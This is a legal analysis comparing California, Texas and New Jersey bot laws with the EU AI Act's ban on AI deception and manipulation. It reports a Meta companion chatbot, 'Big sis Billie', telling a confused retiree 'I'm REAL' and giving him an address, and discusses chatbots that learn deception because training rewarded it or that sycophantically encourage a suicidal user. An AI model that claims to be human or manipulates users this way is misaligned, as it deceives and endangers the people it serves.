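# Laws That Ban AI Deception Only for Certain Purposes, and What They Leave Out

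## What a ban on deception has to define

A purpose-limited ban on AI deception forbids using an AI system to deceive people only when the deception serves a purpose named in the statute, usually a sale or a vote. A conduct ban forbids a kind of behaviour, such as manipulation, without listing purposes, so the same lie can be legal under one kind of ban and illegal under the other. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* is purpose-limited, while the manipulation clause in the EU AI Act's chapter *Prohibited AI Practices* is a conduct ban.

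Suppose a user of a companion app, which offers conversation with an artificial character, asks whether the character is a real person. The chatbot says yes and recommends the premium subscription, which the user buys. A lonely man using the free version asks the same question, gets the same answer, and stays up talking. A statute that forbids posing as a human in order to sell something covers the first conversation. It covers the second only if keeping the man talking counts as selling, which it does not on an ordinary reading of the words.

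The sale is hypothetical, but something close to the late-night lie has happened. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, described Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had survived a stroke and had begun having bouts of confusion. He exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta had created for Facebook Messenger. When he repeatedly asked whether she was real, the chatbot told him "I'm REAL" and gave him a New York address. He fell while hurrying to the train and died three days later. A notice at the top of the chat identified the messages as AI-generated, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the character's name. Horwitz's account mentions no attempt to sell him anything.

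### Deception and its neighbours

The dictionary definition of deceiving, causing someone to believe what is false, is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the usual counterexamples: a white object that looks red in a certain light would count as a deceiver, and so would a speaker who passes on a mistake in good faith. Many philosophers therefore require intention. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Other philosophers accept that deception can be inadvertent.

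Some features of deception are the same on either view. Deception has to succeed, so a liar whom nobody believes has not deceived anyone. It doesn't require a false statement, or any statement. An unmarried person can deceive by wearing a wedding ring, and people can also deceive by staying silent or by making a true remark with a false implication. On many accounts, prolonging a false belief is deception, just as causing one is. The philosopher Thomas Carson goes further and doesn't require the deceiver to believe that the claim is false. In one example, a man with no opinion about the condition of a bridge convinces a woman that it is safe, when it is in fact dangerous. On Carson's account, he has deceived her. A company that has never formed a view of what its chatbot tells people about itself looks more like this man than like a liar.

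A legislature can avoid the dispute by defining deception as causing or sustaining a false belief, and treating any state of mind behind it as a separate requirement that the statute may include or omit. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* come close to this. They describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy.

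Honest errors also create false beliefs. Generative models hallucinate, producing fabricated or incorrect material that their developers did not intend. The European Commission suggests that incidental hallucination may fall outside the ban, particularly where the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health and elections. But its guidelines apply the ban to a system that has learned to deceive because deception improved its performance, even if no human wanted that. Either process could lead a chatbot to claim to be human. It may be echoing training text that humans wrote about themselves, or training may have rewarded the claim because users who believe it stay longer, and the transcript would look the same in both cases.

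Manipulation is harder to pin down. Philosophers commonly distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most attempts at a definition into three rough families:

- Influence that bypasses reason, for example by staying hidden. Nagging and guilt trips are a problem here, since the target can hardly fail to notice them.
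- Trickery, which extends deception from false beliefs to inappropriate emotions and bad reasons. This fits Iago's treatment of Othello but again struggles with nagging.
- Pressure that falls short of coercion. This fits nagging and leaves out pure misdirection.

Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more of the examples but doesn't explain what they have in common. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter that reviews attempts to define manipulation, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture it. Regulators have to act without one, and the Commission's guidelines describe techniques that are designed or objectively aim to influence, alter or control behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choices. A companion chatbot that keeps sending messages after its user has said goodnight might well meet that description without making a false statement,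 and a ban on deception alone would not cover it.

The guidelines use "persuasion" to mean openly giving people accurate and relevant information and leaving them able to weigh it. Recommendations based on transparent algorithms and on preferences that the user controls are persuasion, while secretly reading shoppers' emotions to offer them more expensive goods at a weak moment is manipulation. An emotional appeal is not manipulative by itself. A graphic warning about smoking, for example, appeals to emotion but is not obviously manipulative.

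Mere non-disclosure means staying silent about a fact, here that the speaker is artificial, without doing anything to create a false impression. A chatbot that is obviously artificial deceives no one by not saying so. Criminal law generally does not punish silence alone. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, an omission without any action creates liability only if the statute expressly makes it sufficient or another law imposes a duty to act. A legislature that wants chatbots to disclose that they are artificial therefore does best to put that duty in a statute.

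A further distinction, independent of the earlier ones, is between identity deception, which makes a person believe that an AI system is a human being, and content deception, which makes a person believe something false about anything else. A chatbot that poses as a human nutritionist but gives sound advice commits only identity deception, while a clearly labelled chatbot that invents a cure for diabetes commits only content deception. A label remedies only the identity deception. Wongbandue was deceived in both ways, since the chatbot told him "I'm REAL" and gave him an address where it said a woman would be waiting.

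### The parts of a prohibition

Lawyers take a prohibition apart into elements, each of which needs proof. An invented rule shows the usual ones:

*A company that operates a chatbot must not use it to tell a consumer that it is human, knowing this to be false, in order to sell a subscription, if the consumer believes the statement and loses money. A clear notice that the chatbot is artificial is a defence. The attorney general may sue.*

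| Part | Words in the invented rule | Another choice open to the drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | a company that operates a chatbot | add the company that built it |
| Conduct | tell a consumer that it is human | any misleading impression, such as a human name and photograph |
| Mental element | knowing this to be false | intent to mislead, or no mental element |
| Purpose | in order to sell a subscription | add votes or donations, or drop the list |
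| Effect | the consumer believes the statement | a reasonable consumer would be likely to believe it |
| Harm | loses money | significant harm of any kind |
| Defence | a clear notice | no defence |
| Enforcer | the attorney general | a regulator, or the injured consumer |

An effect test depends on what a practice does, or is likely to do, and requires no proof that anyone meant it. A harm threshold sets how much damage a practice must cause or threaten before the ban applies. A disclosure defence exempts a company from liability if it has clearly identified its bot as a bot.

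The invented rule excludes the lonely man for two separate reasons, because nobody was selling to him and because he lost no money. Removing the words about subscriptions would not help him while the words about money remained. A rule without a purpose limit can therefore cover less than it seems to if its harm threshold is high.

### Grades of mental element

Criminal law has the most exact vocabulary for states of mind. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Model Penal Code urged legislatures to replace words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four graded terms. New Jersey and other states adopted the scheme, and the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022) repeats the Code's phrase for the highest grade, a person's "conscious object". The Code does not govern civil statutes about chatbots, but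 those statutes use the same words.

Intent, which the Code treats as a synonym for purpose, means that the person is trying to do the act or bring about the result. A product manager acts with intent if she instructs the chatbot to deny being artificial because she wants users to believe it. Knowledge means awareness that a result is practically certain. Her successor acts with knowledge if he or she deletes the instruction, sees in the test logs that the chatbot still convinces nearly everyone who asks that it is human, and regrets this but launches anyway. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A manager is reckless if she reads a tester's report that the chatbot often claims to be human and launches without looking into it. Negligence means that the person should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't, as when nobody at the company thought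 to ask the chatbot what it was before releasing it. Both recklessness and negligence require a gross departure from proper conduct.

Strict liability, which the Code calls absolute liability, requires no mental element. If a chatbot told someone that it was human a week after release, the company would be liable even if it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot had passed. The Code limits strict liability to minor offences that it calls violations and to offences under other statutes where a legislative purpose to impose it "plainly appears".

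Proof of a higher grade satisfies a requirement for a lower one, but not the reverse. A rule that requires intent to mislead would therefore not cover the successor who launched with regret, because she knew what the chatbot would do but did not want it. Under the Code, people who are aware that a fact is highly probable count as knowing it, unless they actually believe the contrary, so a manager gains little by choosing not to open the logs.

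### Three meanings of "purpose"

Much confusion about these laws comes from the word "purpose", which can mean an aim that somebody is trying to achieve. Purpose-limited bans use it this way, so the evidence is anything that reveals a state of mind, such as emails, design documents and instructions to the chatbot. An aim may be conditional. Under the Code, a company generally still has the forbidden purpose if it wants its chatbot to pose as human only with users who seem ready to pay.

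The word "purpose" can also mean the field in which conduct takes place, as in using a photograph "for commercial purposes". A statute that uses the word in this sense has a setting trigger. The claimant has to show that the conversation happened in a particular setting, such as a consumer sale, but does not have to prove anyone's aims.

Purpose can also mean the declared use of a product. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. Despite the word "intended", a regulator can establish this largely from the company's own documents. One weakness is that the company writes those documents. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses that depart from the declared one but that human behaviour makes predictable.

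If a statute forbids chatbots to pose as human "for commercial purposes", its application to the lonely man depends on whether the phrase refers to an aim, a field or a declared use. If it refers to an aim, the claimant has to show that someone meant the lie to make money. The company will reply that it meant to offer him companionship, or that nobody intended anything. In response, the claimant can cite Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher whom Horwitz interviewed, who pointed to social media's long-standing business model of encouraging more use to raise advertising revenue. But the claimant then has to connect that general incentive to this lie. If the phrase refers to a field, the case is much easier, because a business was running a consumer service, and the remaining argument is over whether a free service counts. If it refers to declared use, the outcome depends on the marketing, and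 an app that its maker advertises as emotional support may escape the ban where a shopping assistant would not.

### Who answers, and how much proof it takes

The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. US statutes usually call it the developer. The deployer is the person or company that uses the system under its own authority. The user, as the term is used here, is the person talking to the system. One company can be both provider and deployer, as Meta apparently was with Big sis Billie, but members of the public build most characters on Meta's platforms from a Meta template. The EU AI Act excludes personal, non-professional activity from its definition of a deployer, so a hobbyist who builds a flirtatious character for fun is probably not a deployer, and attention shifts to the company that supplied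 the template.

In an ordinary American civil case, the claimant must show that each required fact is more likely true than not. This standard, called the preponderance of the evidence, is much lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence makes it 95 per cent likely that a chatbot claimed to be human but only 40 per cent likely that the company intended this, a claim that depends on intent fails.

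### The main laws

The EU AI Act forbids manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that materially distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, whatever the technology. Horwitz reports that New York requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Maine also requires disclosure. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the aim of inciting people to self-harm, violence or crime. California forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a sale or a vote.

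## Bans that require a deceptive purpose: California and Texas

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) added a short chapter on bots to the state's Business and Professions Code. The governor approved the bill on 28 September 2018, and the chapter took effect on 1 July 2019. Section 17940 defines its terms, section 17941 contains the ban, and section 17942 deals mainly with how the chapter relates to other laws. The wording of the ban was still the same in September 2025. Texas passed a longer statute on AI in 2025. Its clause on manipulation also depends on a person's purpose, but it does not mention deception, although earlier drafts did.

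### California's nested aims

Section 17941 applies when a person uses a bot to communicate or interact with "another person in California online". The deployer can be anywhere, and can be an individual, a company or a government body. The claimant then has to prove three aims:

- The deployer intended "to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" (the identity element).
- The identity deception had "the purpose of knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication" (the content element).
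- The deployer wanted the content deception to "incentivize a purchase or sale of goods or services" or to "influence a vote in an election" (the sale-or-vote element).

Each aim has to serve the next. Suppose an online shop runs a bot called Dana, which poses as a human employee and tells visitors that a pair of boots is waterproof. The shop knows the boots leak. It wants visitors to think Dana is human so that they trust what they read, and it wants them to believe the boots are waterproof so that they buy a pair. All three elements are present. Changing one fact at a time shows what each element excludes.

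| What the shop does | Result under section 17941 |
|---|---|
| Dana poses as human and calls the leaky boots waterproof | Covered |
| Dana poses as human but describes the boots accurately | Probably not covered, because there is no content deception |
| A clear label identifies Dana as a bot, and Dana calls the leaky boots waterproof | Not covered, because of the disclosure defence |
| Staff forget to label Dana but have no wish to pass it off as human, and Dana calls the leaky boots waterproof | Not covered, because nobody intended identity deception |
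| Dana poses as human and repeats a supplier's false claim, which the shop believes | Not covered, because the shop did not deceive knowingly |
| Dana poses as human and invents a life story to keep a visitor company | Not covered, because the lie serves neither a sale nor a vote |

The word "knowingly" also helps a shop that never tested the boots and, like the man at the bridge in Thomas Carson's example, has no opinion about them. If a court gave "intent" its Model Penal Code meaning, a manager who knew that visitors thought Dana was human, and regretted it, would also escape liability.

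The ban is broad in that it requires no proof of effect or harm. The claimant does not have to show that any visitor believed Dana, bought the boots or lost money. A shop that uses the bot with the three aims breaks the law even if the bot fools no one.

### The truthful impostor

Summaries of this sentence most often leave out the content element. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had pressed for amendments to the bill, described the final law as requiring a label on all bots used to influence a commercial transaction or a vote. Under that description, Dana would need a label if it posed as human, even if it told the truth about the boots. The statute's wording suggests otherwise. If the shop wants visitors to think Dana is human only because people buy more from humans, and everything Dana tells them about the boots is accurate, the deception about identity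 does not serve any deception about content.

A claimant could reply that a bot's identity is sometimes part of its content. If a visitor asks whether Dana is a real person and Dana answers yes, the answer is a false statement within the communication. This argument is strongest where the false identity supports the sales pitch, as when a bot recommends a skin cream "as a nurse". It is weaker for a bare claim to be human, because any bot that made the claim in words would satisfy both elements with the same sentence, and the content element would be almost redundant. The outcome would also depend on whether a visitor asked, since a bot that relied on a human name and photograph would not have made the statement.

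The bill's history supports the narrower reading. Until June 2018, the draft banned using a bot to communicate with people in California "with the intention of misleading a natural person about its artificial identity", with no further aim required. That version would have covered the truthful Dana and a companion chatbot whose deployer wanted lonely users to think it was human. On 21 June, largely in response to free-speech objections, the California Legislature replaced those words with the nested aims. It therefore probably did not mean the final law to ban identity deception alone.

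*A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, a careful 2019 article by the litigator Richard Schwartz for the trial lawyers' association ABTL, lists two intent requirements: an intent to mislead people about the bot's identity, and a purpose of knowingly deceiving them in order to influence a transaction or an election. His paraphrase leaves out what the second deception has to be about. He does illustrate the transaction-or-election element well with @chp_la, an automated account that posts alerts about California Highway Patrol activity. Even if its operator removed every label and meant followers to think that a human was typing, the operator would not violate the law without also aiming to influence a transaction or a vote.

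### The labelled liar

Under section 17941's disclosure defence, a deployer is not liable under the section "if the person discloses that it is a bot". The defence applies even if the bot says false things. A shop can clearly label Dana as a bot, have it call the leaky boots waterproof, and face no liability under the section, though other laws against false advertising still apply. Most such claims under the section would fail even without the defence, because a deployer who plainly labels a bot is seldom trying to pass it off as human.

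The defence matters more when the bot contradicts its label, as Big sis Billie did in its conversations with Thongbue Wongbandue. Section 17941 requires a disclosure to be clear, conspicuous and "reasonably designed to inform" the people who deal with the bot. A deployer could point to the notice at the top of the chat. A claimant could answer that the notice is not reasonably designed to inform anyone if the first few messages push it off the screen and the bot then contradicts it. The statute does not settle which argument is right.

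Earlier drafts would have given courts more guidance. They called for written disclosures in larger or contrasting type, spoken disclosures at the start of an audio message, and at least four seconds on screen in a video. They also accepted the phrases "is a bot" and "auto-generated" as sufficient. The June amendment removed these details and kept only a general standard. Schwartz's ABTL article predicts that the word "bot" in an account's name or biography would probably meet that standard.

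The same amendment strengthened the defence. Under the earlier text, disclosure created a presumption that the deployer had no intent to mislead, which a claimant could arguably rebut with evidence, but under the enacted text an adequate disclosure defeats the claim.

Section 17941 allows a deployer who has none of the forbidden aims to leave a bot unlabelled. For a deployer who might be accused of having one, a label is the easiest protection. Many people describe the law as a labelling mandate, perhaps because it refers to "the disclosure required by this section".

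### What counts as a bot, and the ten-million figure

Under section 17940, a bot is an online account that runs automatically, with no person behind "all or substantially all" of its activity. An earlier definition covered accounts designed to mimic a person's account. EFF objected that this would have included parody accounts run by hand and missed automated posts from fake organisations. EFF thinks the new wording also excludes simple tools such as holiday auto-replies and scheduled tweets.

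The definition suits the social-media bots of 2018 better than present-day chatbots. Schwartz points out that a customer-service account may fall outside it if a human employee takes over after a few automated exchanges. A deployer might also argue that a chat window on a shop's website is not an "account". Telephone calls may also fall outside the definition, because "online" means appearing on a public-facing website or application.

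Section 17940 also defines an "online platform" as a public-facing website or application with at least 10 million unique monthly visitors or users in the United States for most of the preceding 12 months. EFF took this to mean that the law targets large platforms. Schwartz likewise wrote that the law addresses only bots on social-media platforms of that size and does not affect bots on retail websites.

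The statute does not support that reading. The ban applies to bots that communicate "online", and the definition of "online" has no size threshold. Apart from its own definition, the term "online platform" appears only in section 17942(c), which exempts "service providers of online platforms", including web hosts and internet service providers, from any duty under the chapter. The 10 million figure therefore limits only that exemption, and a bot on a village bakery's website can break the law.

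The misreading is understandable. In the June draft, a bot was an automated account "on an online platform", and a platform could be of any size. In one amendment on 24 August, the California Legislature added the 10-million threshold to the definition of a platform and deleted "on an online platform" from the definition of a bot. If it had made only the first change, EFF and Schwartz would have been right. Legislative staff have also made mistakes with these definitions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, presented as existing law a definition of "bot" that the legislature had discarded seven years earlier.

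Oddly, the threshold means that a web host is expressly exempt only if it serves a giant platform. This should matter little in practice, because the ban applies to the person who uses a bot, and renting out server space is not using one.

### Enforcement through another statute

The chapter names no enforcer, sets no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. Schwartz considers whether a deceived customer could sue anyway. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that a private person can sue for the breach of a statute only if the legislature showed an intent to allow it. The court treated the legislative analysts' silence on the matter as strong evidence that the legislature had no such intent. Schwartz found nothing in the history of SB 1001 to suggest that anyone had considered private suits. The only indication of how the law would be enforced was a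 committee's estimate that the state's Department of Justice would spend tens of thousands of dollars investigating and prosecuting violations, which he reads as less than the cost of one full-time lawyer a year.

The usual route for enforcement is California's Unfair Competition Law. Section 17200 defines unfair competition to include any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill (2018). A business practice that breaks another law is therefore also unfair competition. Section 17941 makes the use of a deceptive bot "unlawful", so a shop that deploys one can face a claim under section 17200. A court can then order the shop to stop, and the attorney general can also seek up to $2,500 for each violation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2019).

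Borrowing is necessary because section 17200 does not list the bot chapter, though it does list false advertising, which a neighbouring chapter of the same code prohibits. The legislature also did not later add an enforcement clause to the bot chapter. AB 410 would have added one, with a $1,000 penalty, and extended the disclosure requirement to bots generally, but it stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

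This route works better against bots that sell products than against bots that influence votes. Section 17200 covers business practices, and a foreign agency or unpaid activist who runs bots to sway an election is not clearly engaged in business. A voter who sued for fraud instead would struggle to prove reliance or financial loss, and Schwartz doubts that the law offers an adequate remedy for that kind of injury. Yet elections were one of the main reasons for the bill. The legislature's analysts cited Russian agents who, before the 2016 election, had published more than 131,000 messages on Twitter and posted material that reached 126 million Facebook users.

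For sales, the act adds little to existing law. Schwartz argues that almost any facts that satisfied section 17941 would also support a claim for fraud or negligent misrepresentation if the customer had justifiably relied on what the bot said. He wonders whether the law will be more than "a cumulative obligation not to defraud". That is slightly too harsh, because a fraud claim needs a victim, whereas section 17941 applies even if the bot deceived nobody. A public enforcer could therefore act before any customer lost money, but would still have to prove all three aims, which is harder than proving that a bot lied.

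### Texas's list of harms

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Texans know as HB 149, came into force on 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) contains its prohibitions. Section 552.052 forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" anyone to do any of the following:

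- commit physical self-harm, including suicide
- harm another person
- engage in criminal activity

The section is headed "Manipulation of human behavior", but its text mentions neither manipulation nor deception. A company that designs a chatbot to urge users to attack their neighbours breaks the law even if a label identifies the chatbot as artificial and everything it says about the neighbours is true. But a chatbot can pose as human and lie about anything else without violating section 552.052, as long as nobody aims to push the user towards one of the three results. Another part of the chapter requires disclosure that a system is artificial, but only from government agencies and in health care.

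It is unclear exactly what the list covers. The word "physical" qualifies self-harm but not harm to another person, so encouraging a user to ruin a former partner financially may count. The final Texas bill supports this reading by directing courts to construe the act broadly to protect people from foreseeable risks of AI. Another clause supports a narrower reading, because it bars courts from construing chapter 552 to impose a requirement that adversely affects anyone's rights, including free speech.

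Whichever reading prevails, the list covers only what the user does to themselves or to someone else. A chatbot that defrauds its user has not incited that person to harm anyone. A harder case is a chatbot that falsely tells a diabetic that insulin is unnecessary. A user who then stops taking it suffers physical harm by their own act, but "commit physical self-harm" suggests an intent to injure oneself.

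"Intentionally aims" is a strict intent requirement, but the chapter contains a stricter one. A developer or deployer breaks the ban on systems that infringe constitutional rights only by acting with the "sole intent" of infringing them, which almost any commercial motive would disprove. Section 552.052 does not include the word "sole", so a company that built a chatbot both to entertain its users and to provoke them to violence could not use the entertainment purpose as a defense. As in California, there is no effect test, so the state does not have to show that any user acted on the encouragement.

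The clause does not cover unintended results. A companion chatbot may learn to agree with whatever its users tell it and end up encouraging a suicidal man. If nobody at the company aimed at that result, section 552.052 does not apply. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, describe this as a deliberate limit that shields developers and deployers whose conduct was inadvertent.

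Section 552.057 comes closest in the chapter to a rule on false identity. It forbids intentionally developing or distributing a system that holds text-based sexual conversations while impersonating or imitating a child. The intent requirement applies only to developing or distributing the system, so a provider can violate the section without wanting anyone to believe that the child is real.

### How the ban on deception disappeared

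Texas lawmakers began with *H.B. No. 1709*, introduced in December 2024. Section 551.051 of the bill was almost a copy of the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation. It forbade AI systems that used subliminal methods, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if "the objective or the effect" was to materially distort people's behavior. The distortion had to impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm.

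That was a conduct ban. Because it included the words "or the effect", the state could have won without proving that anyone had aimed to distort behaviour, although "purposefully" left room for argument about the techniques themselves. A neighbouring section applied a similar test to systems that exploited characteristics such as age, disability or economic situation, but required only "harm". The bill exempted small businesses from all of these provisions.

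The same sponsor, Representative Capriglione, then introduced a narrower bill. The original version of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* addressed manipulation in two sections. One contained the ban on inciting self-harm, harm to others or crime, which had no counterpart in HB 1709's list of prohibited uses. The other, section 551.052, kept the European-sounding heading about circumventing informed decision-making, but the text under it was new and provided that an AI system "shall not intentionally use Deceptive Trade Practices", as defined in chapter 17 of the state's business code.

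This draft was narrower than HB 1709 because it required intention, where the earlier bill had accepted an effect, and because it covered only deception in trade. It was wider in that it had no separate threshold of significant harm. The shop that knowingly used Dana to sell leaky boots could have broken it by selling a single pair, whether or not Dana carried a label. The draft also had a technical flaw. Its wording attributed the intention to the software, so a court would have had to decide whether an AI system can intend anything, or else read the words as referring to the people behind it.

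A House committee removed the section, so the question never arose. The Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency's *Bill Analysis* lists the omission among the differences between the original bill and the substitute, but gives no reason for it. The substitute, which the Texas Legislature took up in April 2025, also made a "person" the subject of the remaining ban and added the words "intentionally aims". LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025) shows that the House passed the bill on 23 April, thirteen days after the committee distributed its report.

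Between the first bill and the final act, Texas replaced a European-style conduct ban with a rule against intentional deception in trade, then dropped that rule as well. Deceptive selling by chatbot remained illegal under chapter 17, which still applied to businesses in general, but the state's main AI statute was left with no general rule against deceiving people.

### Defences, cure period and penalties

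Under section 552.105, a defendant cannot be held liable if "another person uses the artificial intelligence system" in a prohibited way. This clearly protects a provider when a deployer turns its general-purpose model into a tool for inciting violence, and a deployer when a customer tricks its chatbot into doing the same. Read literally, the defence could also protect a provider that designed a system to encourage suicide, as long as someone else used it. A court would probably resist that result, but it would have to depart from the plain wording to do so.

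A defendant also escapes liability if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes that a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial or "red-team" testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the defendant substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the generative-AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology

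Under the statute, compliance with a framework only opens the internal-review route to a defence, and the company must still have discovered the violation. Ferraro and Saber instead treat compliance as a defence in its own right.

The Texas statute does not require a company that discovers a violation to do anything about it. HB 149 as introduced protected a defendant that "discovers and cures" a violation. The committee's substitute dropped "and cures", and the final act did not restore it. A company whose testers found a prohibited feature could argue that the discovery alone protected it, even if it left the feature in place.

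The discovery defence also fits awkwardly with a ban on intentional conduct. A company that deliberately builds a chatbot to incite crime already knows the chatbot's purpose without red-teaming. The defence makes more sense for a large company in which one team acted without the knowledge of the rest, or for a statute with an effect test, which a company could violate without knowing it.

A similar mismatch affects the presumption that the defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", because Section 552.052 forbids an aim rather than requiring care. The phrase made sense in HB 1709, which imposed duties of reasonable care to prevent discrimination and gave the presumption only to companies that had complied with their duties. In the final act the presumption is automatic, although the state can rebut it with evidence.

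Only the attorney general can sue, and the chapter expressly rules out private actions. A bereaved family can file a complaint on the attorney general's website, which may lead to a demand for information. Before suing, the attorney general must send a written notice that identifies the alleged violation and then wait 60 days. If the company cures the violation within that time, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent a repetition, the attorney general cannot sue. HB 1709 allowed only 30 days. That bill and the committee's version of HB 149 would also have required the company to notify the consumer where feasible, but the final act does not.

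The penalties depend on whether a violation can be cured:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, or for breaking a promise made in the written statement to the attorney general
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each uncurable violation
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues

The chapter does not define "curable". A violator could presumably cure a violation by removing an instruction from a chatbot before anyone has followed the chatbot's advice, but could not cure one that had ended in a death. The attorney general can also seek an injunction and legal costs, but cannot collect a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. If a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends further action, a state agency may suspend or revoke the violator's professional licence and impose an additional penalty of up to $100,000.

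### Listing purposes and listing harms

The two statutes share a dependence on aims and differ in most other respects.

| | California, section 17941 | Texas, section 552.052 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | automated online accounts | almost any AI system |
| Who can be liable | a person who uses a bot | a person who develops or deploys a system |
| Role of deception | essential, about both identity and content | none |
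| What the statute lists | the deployer's goals: a sale or a vote | the acts incited: self-harm, harm to others, crime |
| Proof that anyone was deceived or harmed | unnecessary | unnecessary |
| Effect of a clear label | complete defence | none |
| Chance to cure | none in the chapter | 60 days |
| Enforcer | none named; the attorney general can act under the Unfair Competition Law | the attorney general only |
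| Highest penalty per violation | $2,500, under the Unfair Competition Law | $200,000, plus daily penalties |

California's ban depends on what the deployer hopes to gain, while Texas's depends on what the user might do. A bot that poses as a human shopper and lies about a useless diet pill to sell it is covered by the California ban but not the Texas one, because buying a useless pill is neither a crime nor self-harm. An extremist group's recruiting bot that poses as a sympathetic friend and urges teenagers to commit arson is covered in Texas but not in California, because the group isn't selling anything or seeking votes. Neither ban covers a companion chatbot that tells a lonely man it is human and keeps him talking through the night.

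The lists also have different effects. California's list narrows a ban on conduct that most people would already regard as wrong, since deceiving people about who is speaking and what is true is suspect whatever the reason. If the legislature deleted the words about sales and votes, a coherent ban on deceptive bots would remain. Encouraging people to do things is usually harmless, so without its list, the Texas clause would ban AI systems that encourage anyone to do anything, including fitness apps and language tutors. Texas could extend its clause only by naming further harms or by describing the conduct itself, as HB 1709 had done.

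## Duties that apply in a particular setting, whatever the intent

California's bot law applies only to sales and votes, and only to deployers who mean to deceive. A legislature can keep the limit to commerce or elections but drop the need to show intent, usually by requiring anyone who uses a bot in those settings to disclose it. New Jersey legislators made this change to a bill that began as a near copy of California's law.

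### New Jersey's redraft

On 15 October 2018, seventeen days after California's governor approved SB 1001, Assemblyman Andrew Zwicker introduced Assembly Bill 4563, the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2018). The bill repeated California's nested aims almost word for word, along with the disclosure defence and the threshold of 10 million monthly users. Unlike California's law, it also included a scale of penalties.

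The Assembly passed the bill by 75 votes to 1 in January 2019, according to LegiScan's *NJ A4563* (2018). In November the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the aims with a duty to disclose. Both houses passed the new text with no votes against. It became law on 21 January 2020 and took effect that July. The signed version, the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2020), shows the deleted words next to the new ones.

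| | As introduced, 2018 | As enacted, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The bot's identity | intent to mislead the other person about it | no intent required |
| What the bot tells people | a purpose of knowingly deceiving them | irrelevant, whether true or false |
| Link to commerce | deception meant to encourage a purchase or sale of goods or services | use "in connection with" the sale or advertisement of merchandise or real estate |
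| Link to elections | deception meant to influence a vote | use "to solicit support" for a candidate, party or public question |
| Role of a label | a defence | the duty itself |
| Standard for the label | clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform | clear and conspicuous, at the outset |
| Penalties | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 for each later offence | the same, plus injunctions and the state's costs |

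The state has to prove that a bot communicated with someone in New Jersey in connection with a sale, an advertisement or an appeal for electoral support, and that the deployer did not disclose the bot at the outset. It does not have to prove that the deployer intended to mislead anyone about the bot's identity, that the deployer's purpose was to deceive people about content, or that anything the bot told them was false. An investigator could collect much of the required evidence by opening a shop's website and saving the chat. The company's emails and design documents, which would be central to a California case, matter mainly as evidence that software wrote the replies.

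New Jersey's law therefore covers several cases in which Dana's shop could escape California's. If Dana carries no label, the shop breaks New Jersey's law even if Dana describes the boots accurately, the staff forgot the label, or Dana repeats a supplier's false claim that the shop believes. If Dana is labelled, the shop does not break this particular law even when Dana calls leaky boots waterproof.

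The New Jersey senators' redraft also weakened the bill by deleting the requirement that a disclosure be reasonably designed to inform people. A deployer whose bot contradicts its label therefore has a better argument in New Jersey than in California. A notice at the top of the chat is a disclosure "at the outset" even if later messages push it off the screen.

The election clause became narrower in one respect. A bot that poses as a neighbour and falsely tells people that their polling station has moved may influence a vote, but it does not solicit support for anyone. The words "to solicit" also describe an aim, so this half of the law still includes a purpose. But that purpose is innocent and usually clear from the messages.

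The original bill defined a bot as an account whose activity was not "the direct result of a person", and it counted corporations as persons. A company could have argued that its chatbot's posts were the direct result of the company. The enacted definition rules out this argument by referring to a "live natural person".

The senators also deleted the 10-million figure from the definition of an online platform. According to the statement attached to the original bill, the figure limited the exemption for companies that provide services to platforms, which supports reading California's threshold the same way. Deleting the figure extended New Jersey's exemption to the hosts of small websites.

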